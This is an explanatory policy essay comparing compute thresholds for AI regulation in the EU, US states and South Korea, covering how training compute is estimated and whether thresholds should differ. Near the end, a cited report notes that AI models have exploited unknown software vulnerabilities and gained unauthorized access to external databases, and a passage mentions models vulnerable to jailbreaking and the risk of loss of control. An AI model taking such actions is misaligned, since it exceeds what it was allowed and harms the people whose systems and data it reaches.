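# Should Countries Set Different Compute Thresholds for AI Regulation?

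## Compute thresholds and how they differ between jurisdictions

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on the developer of an AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have adopted one ten times higher, at 10^26. A company that trains a model between the two thresholds can therefore have a long list of duties in the EU but not the corresponding duties in California. Some people think such differences are useful and want to keep them (deliberate divergence), while others want jurisdictions to use the same threshold and the same way of counting compute (harmonization).

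### What training compute measures

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to the car's speed. Training compute is easy to confuse with processor speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100, a processor built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice, since processors rarely run at their rated speed.

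Multiplying processors, hours and speed is one of two ways to estimate training compute that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe. The other starts from the design of the model and needs only two figures:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four happen when the training program works out how the parameter should change. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

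Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The same model would reach the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

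Developers choose both inputs, so they know them, at least roughly, before training starts. Heim and Koessler consider this one of the main advantages of compute for regulators, who can't test a model's capabilities until it exists or count its users until it is released. A company that rents out processors can also check how many operations a customer ran without seeing the customer's code, and because processors are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

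Compute is relevant to danger because it is linked to capability. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase compute along with parameters and data. Models with lower error have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands. Particular abilities can improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues add that the correlation has weakened as developers draw more capability from methods outside the main training run. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use the threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and to choose safeguards based on what they find.

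### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU, California and South Korea have compute thresholds in force. New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, but they do not apply to developers until January 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Threshold | Revenue test | What counts as training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force; duties apply from August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | All activities meant to raise capability before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity |
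| California | In force from January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York | Enacted; enforcement from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
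| Illinois | Enacted; most provisions from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Close to California's, with published frameworks from 2028 and yearly independent audits |
| South Korea | In force from January 2026; no fines for at least a year | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two further conditions | None for these duties | In a draft notice: all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, with an exclusion | Manage risks across the model's life cycle, monitor and respond to incidents, submit results to the ministry |

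Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes which compute counts toward the threshold.

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, distinguishes "frontier developers," who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, from "large frontier developers," who also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes the law's duties, which mostly concern disclosure.

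New York's definition has changed since the legislature first passed the RAISE Act, and some summaries are out of date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client note, still lists a training cost above $100 million as part of New York's definition. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such test. It uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California, and the same wording to count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls Illinois's threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two states. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

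South Korea set its threshold in a presidential decree rather than in the statute. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as "at least" 10^26, while the other four laws require more than the stated figure, but this difference has no practical effect. The Business Software Alliance's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a trade body's comment on a draft notice about the safety duties, explains that the model must also use the most advanced technology and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. A model can therefore pass 10^26 without triggering the safety duties. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model anywhere met the criteria, according to Jie's Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

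Several large jurisdictions have no compute threshold in law. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the United Kingdom's code of practice for frontier AI as still emerging and without statutory force. China has no threshold either, although Heim and Koessler cite an early draft of a Chinese AI law that included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI." The United States has no federal threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 executive order created a voluntary regime for frontier models but gave no compute figure and left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

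American states are worth comparing with the EU and South Korea because the US has no federal compute threshold and because the state laws reach developers outside the state. The three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. For these companies, the state laws are in effect the American rules, and a developer in Paris or Seoul has as much reason to care about California's threshold as one in San Francisco.

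### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share safety test results. European negotiators reached final agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

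President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but a California bill had already used the same threshold of 10^26. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, kept the threshold, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

Both figures fit the state of the industry in 2023, but neither marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler stress that the risk at any given amount of compute is uncertain, and that a threshold can be too low or too high without anyone being able to tell in advance. According to the research group Epoch AI, whose count is reported in *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first publicly disclosed model at or above 10^25. The European threshold, set at that level,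 included the leading model of the time, in keeping with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The American threshold of 10^26 was above GPT-4's level, so its reporting duty in effect applied only to future models.

Training compute at the frontier had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about twenty months. Epoch AI counted 33 disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the European threshold of 10^25 by June 2025. Crowell & Moring reported that only a handful exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 in mid-2026, with projections of about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, the American threshold will cover about as many models in 2027 as the European one covered in 2025, which is a similar lag. A fair part of the tenfold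 difference between the thresholds is therefore a difference in timing, because as developers scale up, the successors of models that reach the European threshold will reach the American one.

### The number, the count and the duties

Two laws with the same compute threshold can still treat a model differently, because they count its compute differently or set different requirements for its developer. Comparisons of these laws usually cover only the threshold numbers, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

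Jurisdictions also differ in what they count as training compute, which matters most for models near a threshold. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data, the model exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold only because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation. California's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications," but not synthetic data. A developer just short of California's 10^26 threshold could therefore calculate a lower total under California's definition than under the EU's. South Korea's draft notice includes data preprocessing but lets developers exclude computation that made no substantial contribution to performance. The Business Software Alliance complains that the draft does not define "substantial."

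Differences in what counts toward a threshold matter more when more computation falls outside the main pre-training run. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training alone. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of pre-training compute, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. An extra 14 percent would push a model over a threshold only if it was already close, and it is small compared with a tenfold difference between thresholds. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that synthetic data and self-play blur the boundary between training phases. They recommended counting by default all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. As the other phases grow, a shared threshold alone does less to ensure that jurisdictions cover the same models. There is also still no agreed standard for measuring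 compute.

The duties differ more visibly. In California, a start-up with little revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework because its revenue is below $500 million. The EU has no revenue test, so there the same company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks and meet cybersecurity requirements. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would not change this company's duties, but it would free the developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the systemic-risk duties.

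### Which differences did anyone choose?

Two laws may set different compute thresholds because a government chose to differ, or because the legislatures worked separately, with their own aims and timetables. The divergence is deliberate only if a government chose to keep it. An accidental difference may do as much good or harm, but it is poor evidence that any government weighed the alternatives and found that a different number suited it better.

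The gap between Europe and the United States looks accidental. The American executive order was public for some weeks before the European agreement, so the negotiators could have copied its number. But the Act ties its threshold to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to technological change, and does not refer to an American standard from which Europe meant to depart. California carried an American number forward, and its legislature fought over how few companies to cover. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 53*, records that amendments made to answer the bill's opponents raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold. In the act's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature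 acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. California therefore chose a narrow scope knowingly, but it did so in relation to its own earlier drafts, and the European figure played no visible part.

The states have deliberately aligned their definitions. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then dropped parts of its own definition to match California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the $100 million cost test and a clause that covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation, a technique for training one model on another's outputs. California reviews its definitions every year, and if the federal government adopts one, the review must align the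 state's definitions with it as far as the purposes of the state law allow.

The states did choose to vary the duties they impose. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and New York kept its shorter deadline when it rewrote its law to follow California's. Illinois used the same model but added the yearly audits that California had removed. Legislators adopted these differences with the other state's text in front of them, and a comparison of thresholds alone would miss them.

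South Korea comes closest to having deliberately chosen a different number. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025) explains the choice of 10^26 by citing foreign regulatory trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard," and advances in the technology. A footnote gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 and California's as 10^26. The ministry also said it generally aimed for the minimum necessary regulation. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025) is harsher, arguing that officials wanted a number so high that very few models would ever qualify.

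The two explanations are compatible, but the dates slightly weaken the ministry's. According to Min, its draft of September 8, 2025, already had 10^26. At that point the American "standard" consisted of a federal order revoked more than seven months earlier and a bill, SB 53, that Newsom had not yet signed. Following America may have been more a respectable reason for choosing the lighter option than a way to stay compatible with existing law. Either way, the ministry knew of both numbers when it confirmed the higher one, and nothing comparable has emerged from Brussels or the American states.

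## The case for differing thresholds as policy experiments

Almost nobody planned the gap between 10^25 and 10^26, but governments could keep it to learn which threshold works better. Regulators do not know how much training compute makes a model dangerous enough to justify heavy duties, and both numbers in use are guesses from 2023. If every jurisdiction adopted the same guess, governments would slowly find out how well it works but learn little about the alternatives. With both in force, they can compare two policies at once, and the mistakes should show up in different places. The EU will collect paperwork about harmless models if 10^25 is too low, and serious incidents will involve models that American state laws do not cover if 10^26 is too high. Each government can then copy whichever number worked better without rewriting the rest of its law, because a threshold is a single figure.

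### From ice plants to frontier models

The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to open an ice plant, and a state commission could refuse one where the existing plants were enough. The US Supreme Court struck the law down. Brandeis was not sure that restricting entry to an industry was good policy, but he thought that economic policy, like physical science, would advance by trial and error, and that a state should be free to serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country." According to Cai and Treisman's *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007), Supreme Court justices have since used his remark in opinions defending state control over matters as varied as medical marijuana and jury procedure.

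Brandeis gave a reason to permit experiments, and Listokin (2008) went further in *Learning Through Policy Variation* by giving a reason to seek them out. Listokin argues that when a government can reverse a policy, it should prefer the option with the more uncertain outcome, other things equal, because it can drop a failed policy after one period and keep the benefits of a successful one for good.

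The advantage grows when several jurisdictions can watch one another. In Listokin's example, Policy A yields $50 per period for certain. Policy B costs $20 to set up and has an 8 percent chance of yielding $120 per period and a 92 percent chance of yielding nothing. With future benefits discounted at 10 percent per period, A is worth $500 to a jurisdiction on its own. Trying B, and going back to A if it fails, is worth about $495, so a lone government should stick with A. A second jurisdiction that keeps A at first and switches only if B succeeds next door can expect about $555, which brings the average for the two to about $525. One of them should therefore try B, even though the government that tries it expects to do slightly worse than if it had kept A.

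Listokin applies this reasoning wherever a policy has observable, correlated effects in several places with separate governments, and policymakers care about the results in all of them. These conditions don't require a federation. Listokin mentions differences between countries as another source of useful variation, but warns that two countries may differ so much that a result in one predicts little about the other.

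The example also assumes that a failed policy does no lasting damage and no damage outside the jurisdiction that tried it. On the same figures, if B's failure also caused a one-time loss of about $55 in either jurisdiction, it would cancel the combined gain from experimenting. That loss is little more than one period's benefit from Policy A. Listokin accepts the general point that when a policy's effects are irreversible, uncertainty about them becomes a drawback and caution makes sense.

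Setting a compute threshold too high is riskier than setting it too low. A threshold that is too low burdens developers until the government raises it, but one that is too high may leave a dangerous model unexamined, and lowering it later won't undo the harm. That harm may well fall on people in other countries, whereas Oklahoma's neighbors had little to fear from a bad ice law. The argument for experimentation therefore supports a jurisdiction that wants a lower threshold than its neighbors more strongly than one that wants a higher threshold.

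Some writers on AI policy now describe laws as experiments too. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by researchers from several institutions, describes "California's experiment in frontier AI governance" as a source of evidence for federal policy. The report starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules but waiting may leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence about risks. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law for leaving "space for experimentation," and says the law's reports should help lawmakers refine the rules. In both cases the experiment is the disclosure system. California could run the same experiment with a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more models.

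### Waiting for a neighbor to go first

The classic objection comes from Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A government that tries something new bears the cost and the political risk of failure, while others can copy what works without bearing either. Politicians who want to be reelected therefore have a reason to wait. Listokin quotes her conclusion that "few useful experiments will be carried out" by state and local governments.

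Listokin gives an example with a version of Policy B good enough that a lone government would try it. Trying B is worth $586, against $500 for staying with A. A jurisdiction that waits while its neighbor tries B gets $628, but if both wait, each gets $500. These figures give two pure-strategy equilibria, or pairs of definite choices that both sides would stick to, although Listokin writes that there are none. In each, one jurisdiction tries B and the other waits. The difficulty is settling who goes first. If the two cannot coordinate and each picks at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between trying B and waiting, each tries B about two-thirds of the time, and both wait about 11 percent of the time.

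*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) partly defends Brandeis. In Strumpf's model, a central government can test only one policy at a time, while local governments can test several. Each local government learns more from testing a new policy than from repeating a neighbor's experiment, so the wish to benefit from others' results can lead governments to try different policies, though it can also lead them to wait for others to experiment. This works best when there are many policies to try.

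No jurisdiction has to volunteer to test a compute threshold, since both numbers are already law. Other jurisdictions seem to have copied these numbers rather than waited for results. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition before California had completed its first review of how it was working, and South Korea's ministry cited the American number. Five jurisdictions now have thresholds, but four of them use the same number, so they are testing only two.

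Political scientists have struggled to show that governments learn from one another's results. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What?*, quotes an earlier judgment that systematic evidence of such learning "has been limited," but thinks this may be too pessimistic. Gilardi suspects that researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of lesson, because governments may care as much about a policy's political effects as about its practical ones. The American thresholds fit this account rather well. After one bill was vetoed, California's legislators wrote another that the governor would sign, and New York and Illinois then had a definition that had already survived the legislative process. These events don't show whether 10^26 covers the right models.

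### Experiments that neighbors cannot use

Even governments that do experiment may choose the wrong experiments. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models two districts, which could equally be two countries. Each picks a policy somewhere on a line, say from lenient to strict. Each has a favorite point on the line and loses more the further its final policy is from that point. A district can then experiment with its policy, which lowers its payoff by k. With probability p the experiment succeeds and raises the payoff from that policy by 1 for any district that uses it. Once both districts have seen the results, each keeps its own policy or adopts its neighbor's.

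Suppose the neighbor is experimenting. A district that also experiments gains the full 1 only if it succeeds and the neighbor fails, which has probability p(1 − p). If both succeed, which has probability p², the district could have had a successful policy for free by copying. All it gains then is that it avoids the extra loss of living with a policy designed for someone else. So it experiments only if

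p(1 − p) + p² × (extra loss from using the neighbor's policy) ≥ k

The closer the neighbor's policy is to what the district wants, the smaller that extra loss is, and the more tempted the district is to copy the policy instead of experimenting. A district that wants its neighbor to keep experimenting therefore has a reason to choose a policy the neighbor would dislike. When both districts do this, their policies move further apart and away from what each district prefers, and both end up worse off than if each had experimented with its favorite policy.

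The distortion can be large. In one of Callander and Harstad's examples, an experiment has a one-in-three chance of success and costs 1/4, and a district's loss equals the square of the distance between a policy and its favorite. If two districts' favorite policies lie 0.3 apart, the model's formulas imply that they will experiment with policies about 0.83 apart when left to themselves, while the best distance for the pair is about 0.17, so that each can use the other's success.

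Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central government to impose one policy on both districts after the results are in. It picks the successful policy if only one succeeded, and otherwise the one closer to the median voter's preference. This is wasteful, because a district may have to give up a successful policy. But the prospect of it encourages districts to experiment, because one that doesn't risks having to adopt its neighbor's failed policy. The two can therefore choose more similar policies without either giving up on experimenting. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. In the example, it reduces the distance between the two policies from 0.83 to about 0.56 and leaves both districts better off.

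The tournament helps only if experiments are more likely to fail than to succeed, because districts are motivated by the risk of being stuck with another district's failed policy. If each experiment succeeds with probability p, leaving the districts alone is always better once there are at least 1/p of them. With five jurisdictions, the chance of success would have to be below one in five before later harmonization could help. Payments work better in the model. If districts that copy a policy pay the district that developed it, the right payment produces the best outcome without a central government. Listokin similarly suggests federal grants to states in place of federal laws that override theirs. Nobody has proposed that California pay the EU for what it learns from EU regulation.

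The model predicts that fairly similar districts will exaggerate their differences to discourage copying, but the American states adopted identical compute thresholds. A tournament is conceivable inside the United States, where Congress could one day impose a single definition, but no government could impose one on the EU, California and South Korea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, recommends a similar sequence, in which states pioneer new policies while working toward harmonization. Its reason is to spare developers the burden of complying with many different rules, so its argument does not rely on the tournament. The model also assumes that everyone can see which experiment succeeded, which is a demanding assumption for compute thresholds.

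### What governments can learn from two thresholds

Leaving aside differences in how they count compute, the EU and California thresholds give different results only for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Only these models can provide evidence about which threshold is better.

Developers usually offer the same model in both places, whereas in a clean experiment half of those models would fall under each rule and researchers would compare the results. If a company evaluates a model and improves its cybersecurity because the EU requires it, American users also get the safer model. If the model then causes no harm, the European rule may be the reason, or the model may have been harmless all along. If it causes harm in California, that is evidence against the European rule as well, because the model had been through the European process.

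Some models do reach only one market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies have sometimes released frontier models late in those markets, or not at all. These cases are a poor substitute for a control group because developers decide which models to hold back, so the missing models may differ from the rest. The compute threshold is also only one of many rules that could make a company hesitate. Researchers usually avoid this kind of problem by assigning treatments at random. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin's *Randomizing Law* (2011) explores that approach for legislation, and Wiseman cites it as a critique of the claim that states making independent choices provide a kind of laboratory.

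Information about models in the band also comes from only one jurisdiction, because their developers must report to the European Commission but have no corresponding duties in California. If the filings show little to worry about, the Commission can learn that its threshold is too low. To learn that its own threshold is too high, California would have to rely on European filings or press reports, or wait for a disaster. This weakens the experimental argument, because the useful evidence comes from the lower threshold, and the EU would collect just as much of it if California also used 10^25.

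Direct testing can supply some of the missing evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's 10^26 threshold, even though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (attacks that take control of a model or get around its safeguards). This is evidence that the threshold misses some models worth examining. The center could have run these tests even if every country had the same threshold.

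Countries could compare the two thresholds by counting serious incidents, but these are rare. In a hypothetical example, if 40 models fell between them and each had a 5 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year, the chance that none had one would be 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. A year without a serious incident would therefore be weak evidence that the models are safe.

Comparing two rules is harder still. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the better rule halves the yearly incident rate to 2.5 percent. The chance of a year with no incidents rises to about 36 percent, less than three times the chance under the other rule. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need roughly 900 model-years of data under each rule. With 40 models under each, that would take more than 20 years. Training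 compute grows so fast that by then the models in the band would be far behind the frontier.

More frequent incidents would speed this up. *Trust but Verify* expects them, and notes that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Underreporting would slow it down. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low in other fields even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. If developers reported only half of their incidents, a true rate of 5 percent would look like 2.5 percent, and regulators would receive no reports in 36 percent of years.

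Governments could also watch how developers behave near each threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will keep models just below 10^26 to avoid the law. If many models stopped just short of 10^26 and few stopped just short of 10^25, that would suggest developers find the American duties more burdensome, or that they lose less by giving up compute at the higher level. The Commission could detect this pattern because it receives notifications about models just under the American threshold. But the pattern would make any comparison of safety less reliable, because models deliberately held below a threshold may differ from the others.

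Differences in duties are easier to study. Once all three American state laws apply, officials can compare incident reports filed under New York's shorter deadline with those filed under California's, and see whether Illinois's audits find problems that companies' own disclosures left out. A company may send every state the report it prepared for the shortest deadline, which would spoil the comparison between New York and California. The audits would still be informative because only Illinois requires them, so any discoveries they produce would clearly result from its law.

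### How the lessons would reach the law

A government that learned something from another's threshold would still need a way to act on it. In California, section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to assess the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and comments from academics, companies, the open-source community and governments. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A year or two of experience can help answer these practical questions, even if it reveals almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The section does not specifically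 mention foreign laws such as the AI Act, though the department could consider them among the "recent evidence and developments" it must assess.

The California Department of Technology can only make recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors removed that power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with the annual report. Changing the threshold therefore takes a new act of the legislature. The department invited public input for the first report until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The State of California's register of required reports listed no filed report as of August 2026.

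The EU has a stronger mechanism, because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without new legislation to keep up with technological developments. So far the Commission has left it at 10^25. In a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues advised using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already counted more than 20 models at or above 10^25, so following this advice would probably mean raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend updating it mainly because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. They add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would no longer be notified automatically about models between 10^25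 and 10^26, and would lose the main source of evidence on whether the higher threshold is safe.

Neither process has yet led to a change in a threshold, let alone one based on the other jurisdiction's experience. Bommasani and colleagues, who first outlined the approach behind SB 53, mentioned the AI Act as international background in June 2025. They had no European results to cite because the EU's duties for these developers did not apply until that August. Those duties will have applied for more than a year when California's first report is due, and the department could use the report to ask what the Commission has learned about models that California's law does not cover. The answer would depend on how much the Commission and the developers were willing to share.

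## The case that thresholds should follow each country's tolerance for risk

Even if every government knew exactly how likely a model was to cause serious harm at each amount of training compute, they might still choose different thresholds. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also burdens more harmless ones. How a government should balance the two depends on how much it minds each kind of mistake, which no measurement can settle. Countries already disagree in this way about other technologies. Germany and France had much the same evidence about reactor safety, but Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

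### The economics of local choice

The economist Wallace Oates gave the general form of this argument, now called the decentralization theorem, in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It concerns public goods, such as parks or street lighting, that a government supplies to everyone in an area. If one town wants two parks and another wants six, a national rule of four parks per town suits neither. Oates showed that letting each jurisdiction supply the amount efficient for its own residents is at least as good as imposing any uniform amount. The gain from local choice grows as tastes differ more, and disappears if they are the same.

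The theorem assumes that the good benefits only the residents of the jurisdiction that supplies it, and that a local government can supply it as cheaply as a central one. It also assumes that local governments choose what is efficient for their residents, while the central government must impose the same level everywhere. A central government that could tailor its policy to each jurisdiction would do just as well as local ones.

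A shared compute threshold fits the assumption of a uniform central policy well. The assumption of equal cost is more doubtful, because a developer can evaluate a model once and give the results to every regulator. The assumption that benefits stay within the country is the hardest to meet, because a safeguard built into a model protects people wherever they use it.

### The right to choose a level of protection

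Trade law similarly lets countries set their own tolerance for some risks. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, in force since 1995, covers food safety and animal and plant health. Each member may choose the level of protection it considers appropriate within its territory, and may go beyond international standards to achieve it. According to the agreement, many members call this the "acceptable level of risk."

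That freedom has limits. WTO members must base their measures on a risk assessment, restrict trade no more than necessary, and not accept arbitrarily different levels of risk in comparable situations if doing so amounts to discrimination or disguised protectionism. Australia lost a case on these grounds in 1998, after Canada challenged its ban on fresh salmon imports. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that Australia could aim even for zero risk. But Australia admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which posed at least as great a disease risk, so its strictness about salmon looked like protection for its fish industry.

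The agreement does not apply to AI models, but its principle would support a government that wanted a threshold of 10^25 for models sold at home when others preferred 10^26. Under the same principle, critics could fairly ask whether that government is as cautious about comparable dangers from other sources. Like the argument for experiments, the principle gives weaker support to a government whose threshold is higher than its neighbors', because the people it exposes to risk may live elsewhere.

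### A model of the best threshold

A simple model makes the argument more exact. A government should oversee a model when the harm that oversight can be expected to prevent is worth more than the oversight costs. The best threshold is the amount of compute at which the two are equal:

c = p(T) × r × L

Here c is the cost of overseeing one model, including the developer's costs; p(T) is the chance that a model trained with T operations causes serious harm; r is the share of that harm that oversight prevents; and L is the weight the country gives to the harm, in money.

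In a hypothetical case, oversight costs $5 million per model and averts 20 percent of the harm. A cautious country that values the harm at $100 billion should oversee any model with at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing it. A more tolerant country that values the same harm at $10 billion should oversee only models with at least a 1 in 400 chance.

To turn these probabilities into compute thresholds, we need to know how fast risk grows with compute. If p rises in proportion to T, so that p(T) = a × T for some constant a, the best threshold is

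T* = c / (a × r × L)

A country that gives the harm a tenth as much weight as another country does therefore sets a threshold ten times higher. If the cautious country's best threshold is 10^25, the tolerant country's is 10^26, the same gap as between the EU's and California's thresholds.

The model can also be used to estimate the losses from a shared threshold. Suppose 40 AI models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and let c be the cost of overseeing one of them. A shared threshold of 10^25 would make the tolerant country oversee all 40, at a net loss of about 24c. A shared threshold of 10^26 would cause the cautious country a much larger loss, about 116c, because it would not oversee some models close to 10^26 that it considers very dangerous. The best compromise is about 1.8 × 10^25, where the two countries' combined loss is still about 19c. Separate thresholds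 would avoid these losses, as Oates's theorem implies. If countries must share one of the two existing thresholds, these results suggest it should be the lower one.

How much thresholds should differ between countries depends on how risk rises with compute, which nobody has measured. If risk grew with the square of compute, a tenfold difference in the weight given to harm would justify only about a threefold difference in thresholds. If it grew with the square root, the same difference in weight would justify a hundredfold difference. And if risk were negligible up to some amount of compute and then jumped, a cautious country and a fairly tolerant one might both set their threshold just below the jump. Different tolerances therefore justify different thresholds only where risk rises gradually with compute.

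Tolerance is also only one of the quantities in the formula. A country's threshold could be ten times higher because oversight costs ten times as much there, or because its regulators prevent a tenth as much harm. A government with few technical staff might sensibly choose a high threshold even if its citizens are frightened of AI.

### When the harm falls on someone else

The main objection is that one country's threshold also affects people in other countries. *Advanced AI Framework*, a June policy proposal by Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists four risks that the company thinks governments should regulate first: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An epidemic started with a model's help in one country would spread to others, and an attacker can use a model from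 almost anywhere.

Suppose a country is as cautious as its neighbors, but only a tenth of the harm from a model would fall on its own residents, and its government ignores the rest. The government then puts a tenth of the true harm into the formula and sets a threshold ten times too high. A more tolerant country that counted everyone's harm could choose the same threshold. An outsider who sees only the two thresholds can't tell which government tolerates more risk and which ignores harm to foreigners.

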